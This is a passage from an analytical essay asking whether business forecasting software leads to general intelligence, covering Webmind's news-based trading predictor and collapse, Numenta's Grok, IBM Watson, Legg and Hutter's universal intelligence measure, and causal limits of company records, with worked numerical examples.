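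Links recorded how nodes were related, how strongly, and with how much uncertainty. Small programs called mobile agents made many of the links. An agent started at its home node, searched the network for nodes with related patterns, and added a link when it found one. For example, an agent from the charcoal node might link that node to reports of warm weather, even though nobody had programmed in a connection between the two.

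The computers could not work on every node at once, so each node had a "heat" that set its share of processor time. A hot node passed some of its attention along its links. For example, if the charcoal node divided 50 units between warm weather and the lease in proportion to link strengths of 0.8 and 0.2, the weather would get 40 units and the lease 10. When a user typed a question, Webmind made a node for it, sent out agents to link it to other nodes, let the attention spread for a while, and returned the hottest relevant nodes as the answer.

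Webmind also needed to connect words to something other than more words. Goertzel's example is "two". The program would find the word in texts and also link it to its own circumstances, such as the two users logged in. It could then use reasoning to extend what it had learned. From the meaning of "big" for a price movement, it might infer roughly what a big upheaval in the Japanese government was.

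The design was based on Goertzel's psynet model, a theory that a mind is a network of agents that recognise and create patterns in one another. The theory left most of the engineering undecided. In *Digital Intuition*, a manuscript from early 2001, Goertzel admitted that it was compatible with a vast number of possible AI systems. This makes the theory hard to refute, because if Webmind failed to think, somebody could always blame the choice of agents.

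### How a news article became a trading signal

Pazer supplied the idea for the first product. At her old job, the analysts who crunched numbers had sat in one room and the analysts who read the news in another, and she wanted a program that did both. Goertzel and Pazer (2003), in *Method of numerical times series prediction based on non-numerical time series*, set out a procedure for this in a patent that they had filed in September 1998. It runs as follows:

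1. Collect a series of news articles, such as every issue of the *Wall Street Journal* for six months or more, and strip out words like "the" and "and".
2. Draw several hundred small sets of words from the articles at random, with perhaps four or five words in each.
3. For each set, count how often its words appear in each day's news. This turns the news into a series of numbers.
4. Measure how closely each series tracks the price to be predicted, on the same day or some days later.
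5. Discard the sets that do badly and breed the others, by swapping in a random new word or by mixing the words of two sets. Repeat for up to several hundred generations.

In Goertzel and Pazer's example of breeding, one parent set contains Asia, yen, Greenspan, Clinton and ruble, and the other contains Syquest, Nasdaq, Russia, correction and rebound. Their offspring might be Asia, Syquest, Nasdaq, Clinton and rebound. The text indicator is the daily count for the winning set, and a trader can use it like any other number.

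The program then bred trading rules in much the same way. Each rule combined the text indicator with ordinary price indicators, and the program kept the rules that would have made the most money on the past prices.

The finance application used very little of Webmind's design for a mind. The procedure in the patent counts words, and an optional parser could at most tell "a train" from "to train". Even in the fuller version that the company ran on its own AI code, the language and reasoning parts were not working at full strength, and the parts meant to give Webmind a sense of itself and of other minds played no role. A good trading result would therefore have been evidence that the news helps to predict prices, but much weaker evidence that Webmind could think.

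### How good were the trading results?

Goertzel's paper reports tests on five markets, each with and without the text indicator. The first pair of columns shows how often the system correctly predicted the market's direction, and the second pair shows its profit from a year of simulated trades.

| Market | Correct, without text | Correct, with text | Profit, without text | Profit, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
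| Dow Jones | 63.5% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 172.3% |
| Eurodollar futures | 53.5% | 81.3% | 22.9% | 134.4% |
| Yen futures | 59.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 118.3% |
| US Treasury-bond futures | 53.7% | 68.2% | 7.8% | 95.8% |
| Cocoa futures | 60.9% | 82.5% | 19.9% | 30.6% |

These numbers are probably too good to be true. The company ran the tests itself, and Goertzel does not say whether it used held-out data, meaning prices and news that played no part in selecting the program's words and rules. Without held-out data, the table would mostly measure how well the program fit the past data used to build it.

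A search this large can find rules that score very well by luck. If it tries 500 rules in each of 500 generations, the sizes Goertzel and Pazer suggest for the word sets, it tests 250,000 rules. A rule that guesses at random has about four chances in a million of getting at least 27 out of 30 trades right, so about one in 250,000 such rules should score 90% or better. Luck has much less effect over a longer test. Over 250 trading days, the best of 250,000 random rules would be right about 64% of the time, close to what the system scored on the Dow without any text.

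These sums give only a rough idea of the danger. The candidates in a breeding program resemble one another, so there are fewer independent chances of a lucky fit. But the program also builds on whatever already fits the past, so it can fit chance patterns much more closely than random guessing would. Knowing how many predictions each percentage is based on would help, but Goertzel doesn't say. Rogers, reporting on the company for the trade press before the launch, wrote that adding text had sharply reduced the number of trades.

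The comparison between the columns doesn't show that the news helped. Adding thousands of words gives the search many more chances to find a rule that fits by luck, so the version with text should do better on data it has already seen even if the news is useless. The period was also unusual. In 1996 and 1997 the concepts that best predicted the Dow and the yen concerned trouble in Asian economies, especially at Asian banks, and a rule learned from one crisis may not work the next year. Later researchers who predicted share prices from news and tested their programs on independent data typically reported accuracy around 10% better than chance.

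The profit figures have further problems. Simulated trades can leave out commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the way a large order moves the price against the trader. They can also mistakenly count price changes that happened before the trader could have acted on the news. The patent allows a comparison between a morning newspaper and that day's closing price, but some of the reaction to the morning's news is already in the price when the market opens. Goertzel calculated the profits for a "fixed drawdown", a set limit on how far the account may fall from its peak, but he doesn't give the limit. A trader who accepts a deeper fall can place larger bets and report a larger percentage profit.

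The company's publicity doesn't quite match the table either. The company told Rogers that text had raised profitability by between 300% and more than 1,100%. The upper figure fits the table's result for Treasury bonds, but the profit on the Dow rose by 170% and on cocoa by only 54%. The company may have been quoting a different round of tests, or only its better results.

### How the company ran out of money

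A week after the closure, Goertzel gave a candid account of how it happened in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001). He had set out to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". Pazer's family provided seed money in early 1998, but it would last only about three months, so the founders planned to use pieces of the unfinished AI to predict the markets and live on the proceeds until the rest was ready.

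Hardly anybody bought the predictor. Goertzel came to think that a better way to predict markets was "an almost impossible thing to sell", because buyers had met too many frauds and too many clever people who were fooling themselves. This is a fair description of the problem, but given the doubts about the test results, the buyers may have been right to hesitate. A record of profitable live trading would have answered those doubts. Goertzel says that the predictor predicted the 1998 market downturn and that the company eventually set up a small fund based on it, but he gives no returns.

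The company survived on investment instead. A column in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in money from wealthy readers, and more than once the cash reached the bank only hours before the payroll went out. A partner in the first venture-capital firm to back the company used to tell people that if it failed, they could at least say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle". Money raised this way during the internet bubble is poor evidence that anyone had examined the design and believed in it, and its disappearance is equally poor evidence that the design was bad.

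While the company still had money, its products came to rely less on the thinking machine it was trying to build. In 1998 the founders had assumed they would build every product directly on this machine, which they called the AI Engine, but they soon found that a simpler program could predict markets without it. In early 1999 they tried to make the market predictor pick out the best posts on financial message boards, and it did this badly. A hundred messages saying that Microsoft was terrible might help to predict the share price, but nobody wanted to read them. This failure is more informative about general intelligence than the table of profits, because what the program had learned from texts for one purpose was of little use for a related purpose on the same sort of text.

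The company then wrote a separate program to sort documents into categories. The program gained a few customers in 2000, including the American office of a Swiss bank. Goertzel claimed it was 98% accurate, against 40% to 60% for its competitors, but didn't say on which documents. The company also had a search engine and a program that recommended goods to online shoppers. The AI Engine contributed rules about which words and concepts go together, which the simpler programs could use as a sort of elaborate thesaurus.

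At one point the company employed 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil. By March 2001, according to Goertzel's manuscript, about 45 people worked on the AI Engine: 30 in Brazil, 14 in New York and one in Melbourne. Although the company had promised one system for everything, it was organised as a research laboratory alongside several ordinary software businesses, with separate groups for market prediction, text categorisation, product development and sales.

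Many of the dot-com companies that might have bought Webmind's products stopped buying anything when the bubble burst. An overseas media company agreed in the summer of 2000 to invest, but withdrew after eight months of negotiation. Goertzel and his colleagues arranged another round of funding, but a large part of it fell through when a scandal broke about one of the investors. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, and its programmers in Brazil, who had known little about the crisis, learned by e-mail that it was their last day.

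### Did the money fail, or the idea?

Goertzel attributed the company's failure mostly to commercial causes. He thought it would have survived if the last big backer had stayed, but he also said it had been unprepared for bad luck. It had no spin-off product that was easy to sell. It hired brilliant engineers when it needed marketers, and it spent weeks helping customers with their data before realising it should charge for the help. He wished he had asked at the start for five years of funding, which designers of new computer chips sometimes get.

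He was right that none of this counts against the idea of a thinking machine, since a company can have a good design and still sell it badly. But the essay also contains less encouraging technical evidence. At the start of 2001 the team finished version 0.5 of the AI Engine, the first with all its modules working together. It had hundreds of interacting settings to tune, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly even to be taught properly. The team hoped to fix the speed by rewriting the core. One engineer had already reduced the most critical parts to about 5,000 lines of code, in a system that had more than 750,000.

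More speed would have let Goertzel begin testing the central question about the design, which was whether the network would grow into a mind if someone taught it. He planned to raise a "Baby Webmind" that would learn language by doing things with its teachers in a simple digital world of files and folders. It would understand moving house, for example, by analogy with moving a file. This part had not yet worked when the company closed, so nobody had been able to run the test.

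For this reason Goertzel's estimates of progress deserve little weight. In the essay he said the machine was three-quarters finished, and in the manuscript he estimated that 85% to 90% of the necessary code was already written. Such figures mean little unless the builders know that the finished system will work. He also forecast a program capable of highly intelligent conversation within one to three years. In its last schedule before it closed, the company planned to have a version that could optimise its own source code in December 2003.

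No such program appeared. Several dozen of the staff kept working unpaid at first, and Goertzel took many of the ideas into later projects, Novamente and then the open-source OpenCog, neither of which has produced general intelligence. A lack of money is a good explanation for the missed deadline in 2003 but a weaker one for the lack of success in the two decades that followed, even though these projects always had far less money than the large AI laboratories.

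By 2010, Goertzel was still working on both halves of the original plan, trading from the news and building thinking machines, but as separate jobs at separate organisations. *Parsing the News for Quants* (Kurdas, 2010) introduces him as chief science officer of a firm called Quant the News and as director of research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A growing number of hedge funds were by then trading on computer-read news, and they did not need general machine intelligence to do it.

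### Numenta's Grok

Webmind built its market predictor to fund its work on general intelligence, whereas Numenta treated prediction as the basis of intelligence itself. Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky, who had earlier built up the handheld-computer maker Palm, founded Numenta in 2005 with the researcher Dileep George. Hawkins had argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, uses one basic method everywhere, which is to learn sequences and predict what comes next. If he was right, a program that predicted business data by the same method would be a step towards general intelligence. Numenta was therefore closer to the method claim than Webmind was, although its method came from neuroscience and not from business forecasting.

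The company promised machines that worked on the brain's principles. In 2012 it brought out Grok, a service that took in a company's continuous streams of data, such as a building's electricity use, and predicted the next values. The program turned each reading into a pattern in which a few dozen out of some two thousand units were active. It learned which patterns tended to follow which, and marked in advance the units it expected to see next. When its expectation was wrong, that was useful too, because it suggested that something unusual had happened. The basic measure was

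anomaly score = 1 − (active units that the program predicted / all active units).

If 40 units became active and the program had predicted 30 of them, the score would be 0.25. A score of 0 meant no surprise, and a score of 1 meant that the program had predicted none of the active units.

Numenta soon narrowed the product. By 2014 it was selling Grok mainly as a way to spot faults in computers that customers rented from Amazon, and in 2015 it licensed that business to another firm. Numenta went back to research on the neocortex and later also worked on making neural networks run more efficiently.

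Grok was more general than Gorry and Scott Morton's decision models in one way, since nobody had to build a new model by hand for each problem. The same program could learn from electricity data or server traffic. But it learned a separate model for each stream, and what it learned from one didn't help with another, so the result was many narrow models. Hawkins's theory of the brain could still be true despite Grok's limited success as a product, because server monitoring may have been a poor business or the program may have captured only a small part of the theory.

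### IBM's Watson

IBM had far more money than either start-up and gave a much more famous demonstration. In February 2011, its program Watson beat the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson found possible answers in a large store of documents, gathered evidence for each, scored the evidence in more than a hundred ways, and combined the scores into a confidence level. It pressed the buzzer only if that level was high enough. The method worked well partly because a quiz clue has a short, definite answer, which is usually the title of an encyclopaedia article.

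IBM promised a new era of "cognitive" computing, in which systems like Watson would advise doctors, bankers and managers, but it never promised that Watson would become as generally intelligent as a person. In 2014 it set up a Watson business group and said it would invest more than $1 billion in the group. IBM came to use the Watson name for a large range of products, many of which had little in common with the quiz-playing program.

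One of them, IBM's Watson Analytics, announced in 2014, was a BI product in the strict sense. A manager at the garden chain could have uploaded a table of sales, typed a question in plain English, and received charts and a prediction. IBM later moved its main features into Cognos Analytics, its older BI software, and withdrew the separate product. Cognos became easier to use, but it still could not do work beyond data analysis, such as dealing with the landlord.

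Medicine was the most ambitious market, and the hardest. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas worked with IBM on an adviser for cancer doctors, and put the project on hold after spending about $62 million. University auditors criticised how the centre had managed the contracts and payments, but said they were not judging the technology, so this well-known failure should be interpreted with caution. Even with better-managed contracts, an oncologist's questions would have been harder than quiz clues, because the relevant facts may be scattered through a patient's untidy notes, experts may disagree, and nobody can confirm the correct answer a few seconds later.

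In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health-data business to an investment firm. The following year it revived the Watson name for watsonx, a platform on which companies use foundation models. These models are trained once on broad data and then applied to many tasks. The broader abilities of watsonx come from these models, not from the quiz program or Watson Analytics.

### What three cases can prove

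Three failures are a small sample. Even if each attempt had had a 20% chance of producing general intelligence, which would be remarkably high, all three would still have failed 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). The cases therefore rule out only the strongest version of the forecast, in which success was nearly certain for anyone who tried. IBM's case barely counts, because the company wasn't trying to build a general mind.

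The failures are also weak evidence that business software was a worse route to general intelligence than the others. Researchers who tried to build general intelligence in those years without selling BI failed too. Goertzel pointed to Cyc, a project that had been writing down common-sense knowledge in a formal language since 1984 and still had no thinking program in 2001. Slow computers or a lack of the right methods may have held back every approach at the time.

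What happened inside the companies is better evidence. Webmind's founders found that their products worked without the AI Engine, and Numenta narrowed Grok from general prediction to detecting faults in rented computers. To make something customers could use, both companies had to drop the parts that were supposed to make it general. Two companies can't establish that this always happens, but they count against the idea that a product and its general intelligence will naturally improve together.

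None of the three tested the plainest form of the product claim, which starts from a business product and builds toward general intelligence. In each case the ambitious technology came first, and people then looked for a business use for it. Goertzel had his theory of mind before he had a market predictor, Hawkins had his theory of the neocortex before Grok, and IBM had a champion quiz-playing system before it had Watson Analytics. Cognos, the product here with the longest history in BI, was never an attempt to build general intelligence.

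## Does getting better at business prediction lead to general intelligence?

Webmind's failure doesn't settle whether the techniques of business prediction and decision-making, extended far enough, yield general intelligence. There is a respectable theoretical case that they do. If intelligence means doing well in many different situations, and doing well depends on predicting what will happen, then better prediction looks like more intelligence.

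### Intelligence as reward in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made this idea precise. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Here an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number for how well things are going. For the garden chain's ordering program, the actions are orders for charcoal, the observations are sales records, and the reward is profit, scaled so that the total can't exceed 1.

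The formula adds up the agent's rewards in every environment and gives simple environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and that keep the total reward to 1 or less.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance.
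- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) is the instruction to add everything up, and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and intelligence tests count that as the right answer, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Under these weights, an agent likewise scores higher on average if it favors simple explanations.

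The best possible agent by this measure is AIXI, a theoretical agent named by Hutter. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen, gives the simpler ones more weight, and predicts from them what would follow each action. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The garden chain does much the same on a small scale when it forecasts charcoal sales and picks the order that loses least on average. On this view, predictive and prescriptive analytics already follow the right procedure, and general intelligence is that procedure applied to any subject.

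I know of no better argument for the method claim, but it depends on what "extended" means.

The chain could make its charcoal forecasts more accurate or widen the range of things its programs consider. AIXI's generality comes from the range it considers, but no computer can run AIXI. Business forecasters have become much more accurate, but their methods give little guidance on how to widen the range.

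Doing well also takes more than prediction. Suppose the chain predicts which customers will stop shopping with it (known as churn) and sends them vouchers. If a customer stays, the chain can't tell whether the voucher worked or the prediction was wrong, because it never sees what she would have done without the voucher. Even with a more accurate churn forecast, the chain would not know whom to send a voucher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats missing data as a basic problem for both predicting and choosing what to do.

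### A specialist and a generalist

To see how the measure treats a narrow program, suppose there are only five environments, with complexities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 bits. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the fourth, which could be ordering charcoal, and 0 in the others. A generalist earns 0.4 in all five.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Added to its score | Generalist's reward | Added to its score |
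|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Fifth | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0625 | | 0.4 |

The generalist scores more than six times as high as the specialist, although it is far worse at ordering charcoal. Making the specialist better at its own task hardly raises its score. Increasing its reward in the fourth environment from 0.9 to 1 would add only 0.1 × 0.0625, or 0.00625. Earning 0.1 in each of the other four would add 0.09375, fifteen times as much.

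Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue. By their measure, it would score below a very simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. The simple program would play terrible chess, but it would find some pattern in many environments, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers' help to handle even a change in the rules of chess.

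Nobody can calculate the real values of K, because proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Legg and Hutter suggested an approximate test, in which the tester runs the agent in randomly generated environments and weights the results by the length of the programs. Legg and Veness took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and warned that building a practical test was "not straightforward".

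The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective* welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor does have odd results here. If the shortest description of the charcoal business takes 1,000 bits, its weight is less than 10⁻³⁰¹. Leases and conversations aren't simple either, so nearly everything people do for a living gets almost no weight. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs.

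Weighting tasks by their importance in human work would be a more natural way to judge general intelligence in the ordinary sense, but the specialist would still score lower than the generalist. With equal weights, it would score 0.2 in the toy example, half the generalist's score. It would win only if its single task carried more than 40% of the total weight, and charcoal isn't that important in human work.

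### Is a better forecast a step towards general intelligence?

The measure implies that perfecting one skill adds little generality, but a defender of the method claim could answer that the skill is still a first step toward general intelligence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists this reasoning among four common fallacies about AI. Her examples of supposed first steps include Deep Blue and Watson.

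The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that a continuous path leads from the earliest programs to AI, which makes even a trivial improvement look like progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards landing on the moon. The mistake is easy to make because a taller tree does bring the monkey slightly closer to the moon, even though it can't get there by climbing better.

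People have had plenty of chances to make this mistake with business programs. Expert systems saved companies a lot of money in the 1980s, and Mitchell attributes the disappointment that followed to their brittleness. The experts who supplied the rules were also relying, without noticing, on common sense that nobody had put into the programs, so the rules failed in unfamiliar situations. More rules about computer orders would have made DEC's program better only at computer orders.

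Still, the fallacy lies in inferring a later success from an early one, and the later success may still follow. Mitchell's list also includes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which somebody had called a "step toward general intelligence". That description looks much more plausible now than in 2021, because GPT-3's successors can do far more.

Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-3 could already translate, answer questions and do a little arithmetic, often badly, without separate training for each. It resembled a weak version of the generalist in the toy example, and its developers later raised its scores in many environments together. Weak performance on many tasks is therefore better evidence of a first step toward general intelligence than excellent performance on one, which is all a charcoal forecaster offers.

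In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, expected researchers to return to building general programs, which would use specialised ones "as tools, much like humans do". Today's language models use calculators, search engines and databases in this way. On Nilsson's account, a general program might one day consult the charcoal forecaster, as the buyer does now, rather than develop from it.

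In 2005 Nilsson proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI, which the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do measures progress so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) considers this test even more demanding than Goertzel's, in which a robot must enrol at a university and earn a degree.

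Nilsson argued against trying to pass his test by building a separate program for every job. He wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach, so that one system could learn any of thousands of jobs. He was giving advice about research and did not prove that separate programs must fail. Building them would take a lot of work, though, because Gorry and Scott Morton's analysts needed a new model for every decision, and a single job contains many decisions.

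### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected to using skill as the measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks by giving it unlimited data or built-in knowledge, but that the system may still be unable to cope with anything new. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it starts with, how much experience it gets, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks.

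Suppose the garden chain starts to sell bird feeders. The forecasting program needs two years of sales records before its forecasts are useful, while the buyer can make a fair guess after the first week. The program may eventually forecast more accurately than she does, but it needs about a hundred times as much sales data. Chollet's definition also takes prior knowledge into account, and the buyer already knew about gardens, winters and customers, so the comparison isn't quite as lopsided as it looks. Even so, improving the program's final accuracy would not make it learn about the next new product any faster.

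Some critics think the definition is too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises doubt about whether efficient learning covers everything people intuitively mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet turned his idea into a set of visual puzzles called ARC, which are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

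In late 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, solved most of the puzzles in the first version of ARC, though its best result took an enormous amount of computation. This is some evidence that a system developed from a text predictor can do more than store skills, but it isn't evidence that a sales forecaster could.

Since Webmind closed, Goertzel has discussed on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 3*) how far developers can get towards human-level AGI by gradually improving narrow systems. He treats this as an open question, but guesses that adjusting neural networks, the layered programs behind most recent AI, won't be enough for problems that need more abstraction.

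Goertzel had become firmer by 2023. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) argues that improving language models step by step is not a practical way to reach human-level AGI. If he is right, the case against getting there by improving a sales forecaster is stronger still, because language models already cover a far wider range of subjects. But his opinion can't settle the question, because he was developing a rival design, OpenCog, which combines several methods, and his forecasts for his own systems had been far too optimistic.

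### Predicting words and predicting departures

Language models are the best reply to all these objections. Their developers begin by training them on a single narrow task, predicting the next word of a text (strictly, the next piece of a word). Yet the models can summarise a lease, write a program or explain a joke. Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argues that machines now seem to have the flexible, general competence that Alan Turing asked about in 1950. Even people who reject that conclusion can hardly say that the models can do only one task.

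In 2007, Legg and Hutter discussed an early form of this idea, Matt Mahoney's proposal to measure a machine's intelligence by how well it compresses text. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a program that predicts the next letter well needs to store only what it failed to predict. The best programs of the time could reduce English to about 1.5 bits per character. People could reach about 1 bit because they also used their knowledge of the world and followed the argument of the text. To match people, a program would need a good substitute for that knowledge.

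Legg and Hutter also reported the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily translate into a general-purpose AI. The success of language models has weakened this criticism but not removed it. Next-word prediction gave the models much of their breadth, but developers then train them further with problems whose solutions a computer can check and with people's ratings of their answers.

A defender of the method claim can point out that churn programs learn in a very similar way. A common penalty for both is

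loss = −log₂(the probability that the program gave to what actually happened).

If a churn program gives a customer a 20% chance of leaving and she leaves, its loss is about 2.3 bits, the same as for a language model that gives the correct next word a 20% chance. Training adjusts the numbers inside each program to reduce its average loss. Many churn programs use a statistical method called logistic regression, and the last stage of a typical language model is a version of the same method with many thousands of possible answers instead of two.

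The two programs must learn different things to reduce the loss. Being able to add helps in predicting the next word of "Two deliveries of 600 bags make a total of". Knowing some legal convention helps with "The tenant shall give the landlord six months' written", and keeping track of the clues helps with the last page of a detective story. The scoring rule never changes, but the texts contain problems from almost every subject people write about. In Legg and Hutter's terms, next-word prediction is a single objective that covers a huge number of environments.

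A typical churn program receives one row of figures for each customer, such as how long she has held a loyalty card, how often she shops and how much she spends. It learns which combinations tend to appear before a customer leaves. It can become very good at this without training on arithmetic, law or detective stories, because none of them would reduce its prediction error.

There is also much less to learn from the answers. If 5% of customers leave in a year, learning whether a given customer left provides about 0.29 bits of information on average. For a million customers that comes to some 290,000 bits, or about 36 kilobytes, and no churn program can extract more than that from the answers. The gap of half a bit per character between the old compressors and people comes to 50 million bits over 100 million characters of text. That is over 170 times as much, and it counts only what the compressors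 were missing. A chain with more customers would have more answers, but most of them would repeat the same few patterns.

Language models also let users describe new tasks in words. If the buyer types in the landlord's letter and asks what it means, a good continuation of that text is an answer. The churn program accepts only a fixed set of columns and returns one probability, so even if it had somehow learned something about leases, the buyer couldn't enter the letter or get an explanation back.

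The accuracy of a program that predicts customer churn will level off once it has used the information in its data, long before it needs to understand much about human life. Perfect prediction may require that understanding, and a defender could argue that it would therefore require general intelligence. A customer may leave because she is moving house, because her neighbour has recommended another shop, or because she has quarrelled with a cashier. But the program can't learn about the quarrel from data that doesn't include it.

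A system with a narrow objective can develop general ability if its training data is varied enough, so critics are wrong to rule out every single-task system. Their objection still applies to systems that make one fixed prediction from one kind of record, because getting better at that prediction gives no reason to expect ability at anything else. Developers who want generality have to change the training data, and some now train models on large numbers of tables for this purpose.

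The garden chain could also add customers' e-mails to the data its churn program uses. To use a complaint about damp charcoal and a ruined birthday party, the program would need some grasp of language, weather and why people get disappointed. A few thousand e-mails wouldn't teach it those things, so in practice the chain would start with a language model that someone else had trained on far more text. The program would then be much more general, but because of that earlier training rather than its own practice at predicting which customers will leave.

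## Can a company's records teach general intelligence?

A churn program uses only a few columns about each customer, but the garden chain has years of records on orders, deliveries, complaints, prices and staff rotas. Thousands of other companies keep similar records. A defender of the method claim could therefore agree that a program learns very little from one small table, and propose training it on everything companies have stored.

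But these records leave out much of what a decision-maker needs to know. They are also hard to collect, so researchers have trained many large models for business data on computer-generated tables of made-up data.

### What would the discount have done?

Records show what happened, while a manager usually wants to know what an action would cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides such questions into three levels:

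1. Association is about what tends to go with what. How often do customers with a discount leave? In symbols, this is P(leave | discount).
2. Intervention is about the effect of doing something. How many customers would leave if the chain gave everyone a discount? Pearl writes this as P(leave | do(discount)).
3. A counterfactual is about a case that has already happened. Would this customer, who left without a discount, have stayed if she had been offered one?

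Knowing everything at one level doesn't, in general, settle the questions at the next. Dashboards and churn programs work at the first level.

Suppose the chain has 2,000 cardholders, half of them at high risk of leaving, and the marketing department sends discounts mostly to the high-risk half.

| Customers | Number | Left | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, with discount | 800 | 320 | 40% |
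| High risk, without | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Low risk, with discount | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Low risk, without | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Everyone with a discount | 1,000 | 330 | 33% |
| Everyone without | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |

In both risk groups, customers with a discount left less often than those without. A dashboard that shows only the last two rows makes the discount look harmful, because customers with a discount left almost twice as often overall. This is because four in five of them were high-risk, compared with one in five of those without a discount.

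To work out what would happen if everyone got a discount, the analyst has to weight each group by its share of all customers, which is a half:

P(leave | do(discount)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

P(leave | do(no discount)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

So the discount would cut departures from 30% to 22.5%. This assumes that, within each risk group, the marketing department didn't choose customers for any other reason related to their likelihood of leaving.

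Now suppose nobody recorded the risk, perhaps because a member of staff picked the customers after talking to them on the phone. The chain then has only the last two rows, and very different explanations fit them equally well.

| What the discount really does | Departures if nobody gets it | Departures if everybody gets it |
|---|---|---|
| It helps, as above | 30% | 22.5% |
| It makes no difference | 25.5% | 25.5% |
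| It drives customers away | 18% | 33% |

In the second story, 38% of high-risk customers and 13% of low-risk customers leave whether or not they get a discount. In the third, the chain sent out discounts at random, and the offer prompted people to compare its prices with a rival's. Each story produces exactly 330 departures out of 1,000 with a discount and 180 out of 1,000 without. No program, however intelligent, could use those records to work out which story was true, and a million more customers in the same proportions wouldn't help. Without some assumption about who got the discounts, the records show only that between 16.5% and 66.5% of customers would leave if everyone got one.

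The chain can instead run a randomised trial. A computer randomly decides, with equal odds, whether each customer gets the discount, so about half of each risk group gets it even if nobody knows who is in which group. If 1,000 customers get the discount and 1,000 don't, the chain should see about 225 departures with it and 300 without. Chance would typically shift the difference by only about 20, so a gap of 75 would be convincing. Large online companies run thousands of trials like this every year. Accidents can sometimes provide the same kind of evidence. When a late delivery left six of the chain's shops without charcoal, the chain learned something about the effect of empty shelves, which it would never have tested on purpose.

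Even a perfect trial leaves some questions at the third level unanswered. Among high-risk customers, 50% leave without a discount and 40% leave with one. If a discount never drives anyone away, it would have kept one in five of the customers who left without one. But if it keeps some customers and drives others away, the share it would have kept could be anywhere from one in five to all of them.

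Many important decisions also can't be tested in a trial. The chain can either buy a rival or not, so it can't compare the two outcomes. If it tests lower prices in one shop, customers may switch from another of its shops nearby, which spoils the comparison. A trial of fifteen-year leases would take fifteen years, and by then shopping might have changed completely. Other trials would be illegal or unethical, such as telling only a random half of customers that a barbecue is dangerous.

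Any system that learns only by watching has this problem, not just one that learns from company records. But a program that is supposed to run a business constantly needs answers at the second level, and more data from the first level is not a substitute for them.

### Getting the records into one place

Collecting a shop's sales records in a data warehouse is nearly a solved problem, but factory records are often in a much worse state. A modern machine may keep its readings in its own memory, where the team working on the next machine can't see them. Other records exist only on paper, or as scanned forms that nobody can search. Engineers usually watch a handful of measurements and ignore the rest.

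The people who hold the data may not want to hand it over. Security rules sometimes forbid it, and in a large company the rules of two departments can contradict each other. A manager may worry that the analysis will make her department look bad, or she may be busy. Palantir, an American company that sells software for combining data, has needed a lot of employees to deal with this. One former employee estimates that at least a third of its staff in 2016 and 2017 went out to customers to set up databases, teach people to use them and negotiate for access. The same person remembers a company that required would-be suppliers to spend more than $1 million on a secure room for its data before it had agreed to buy anything.

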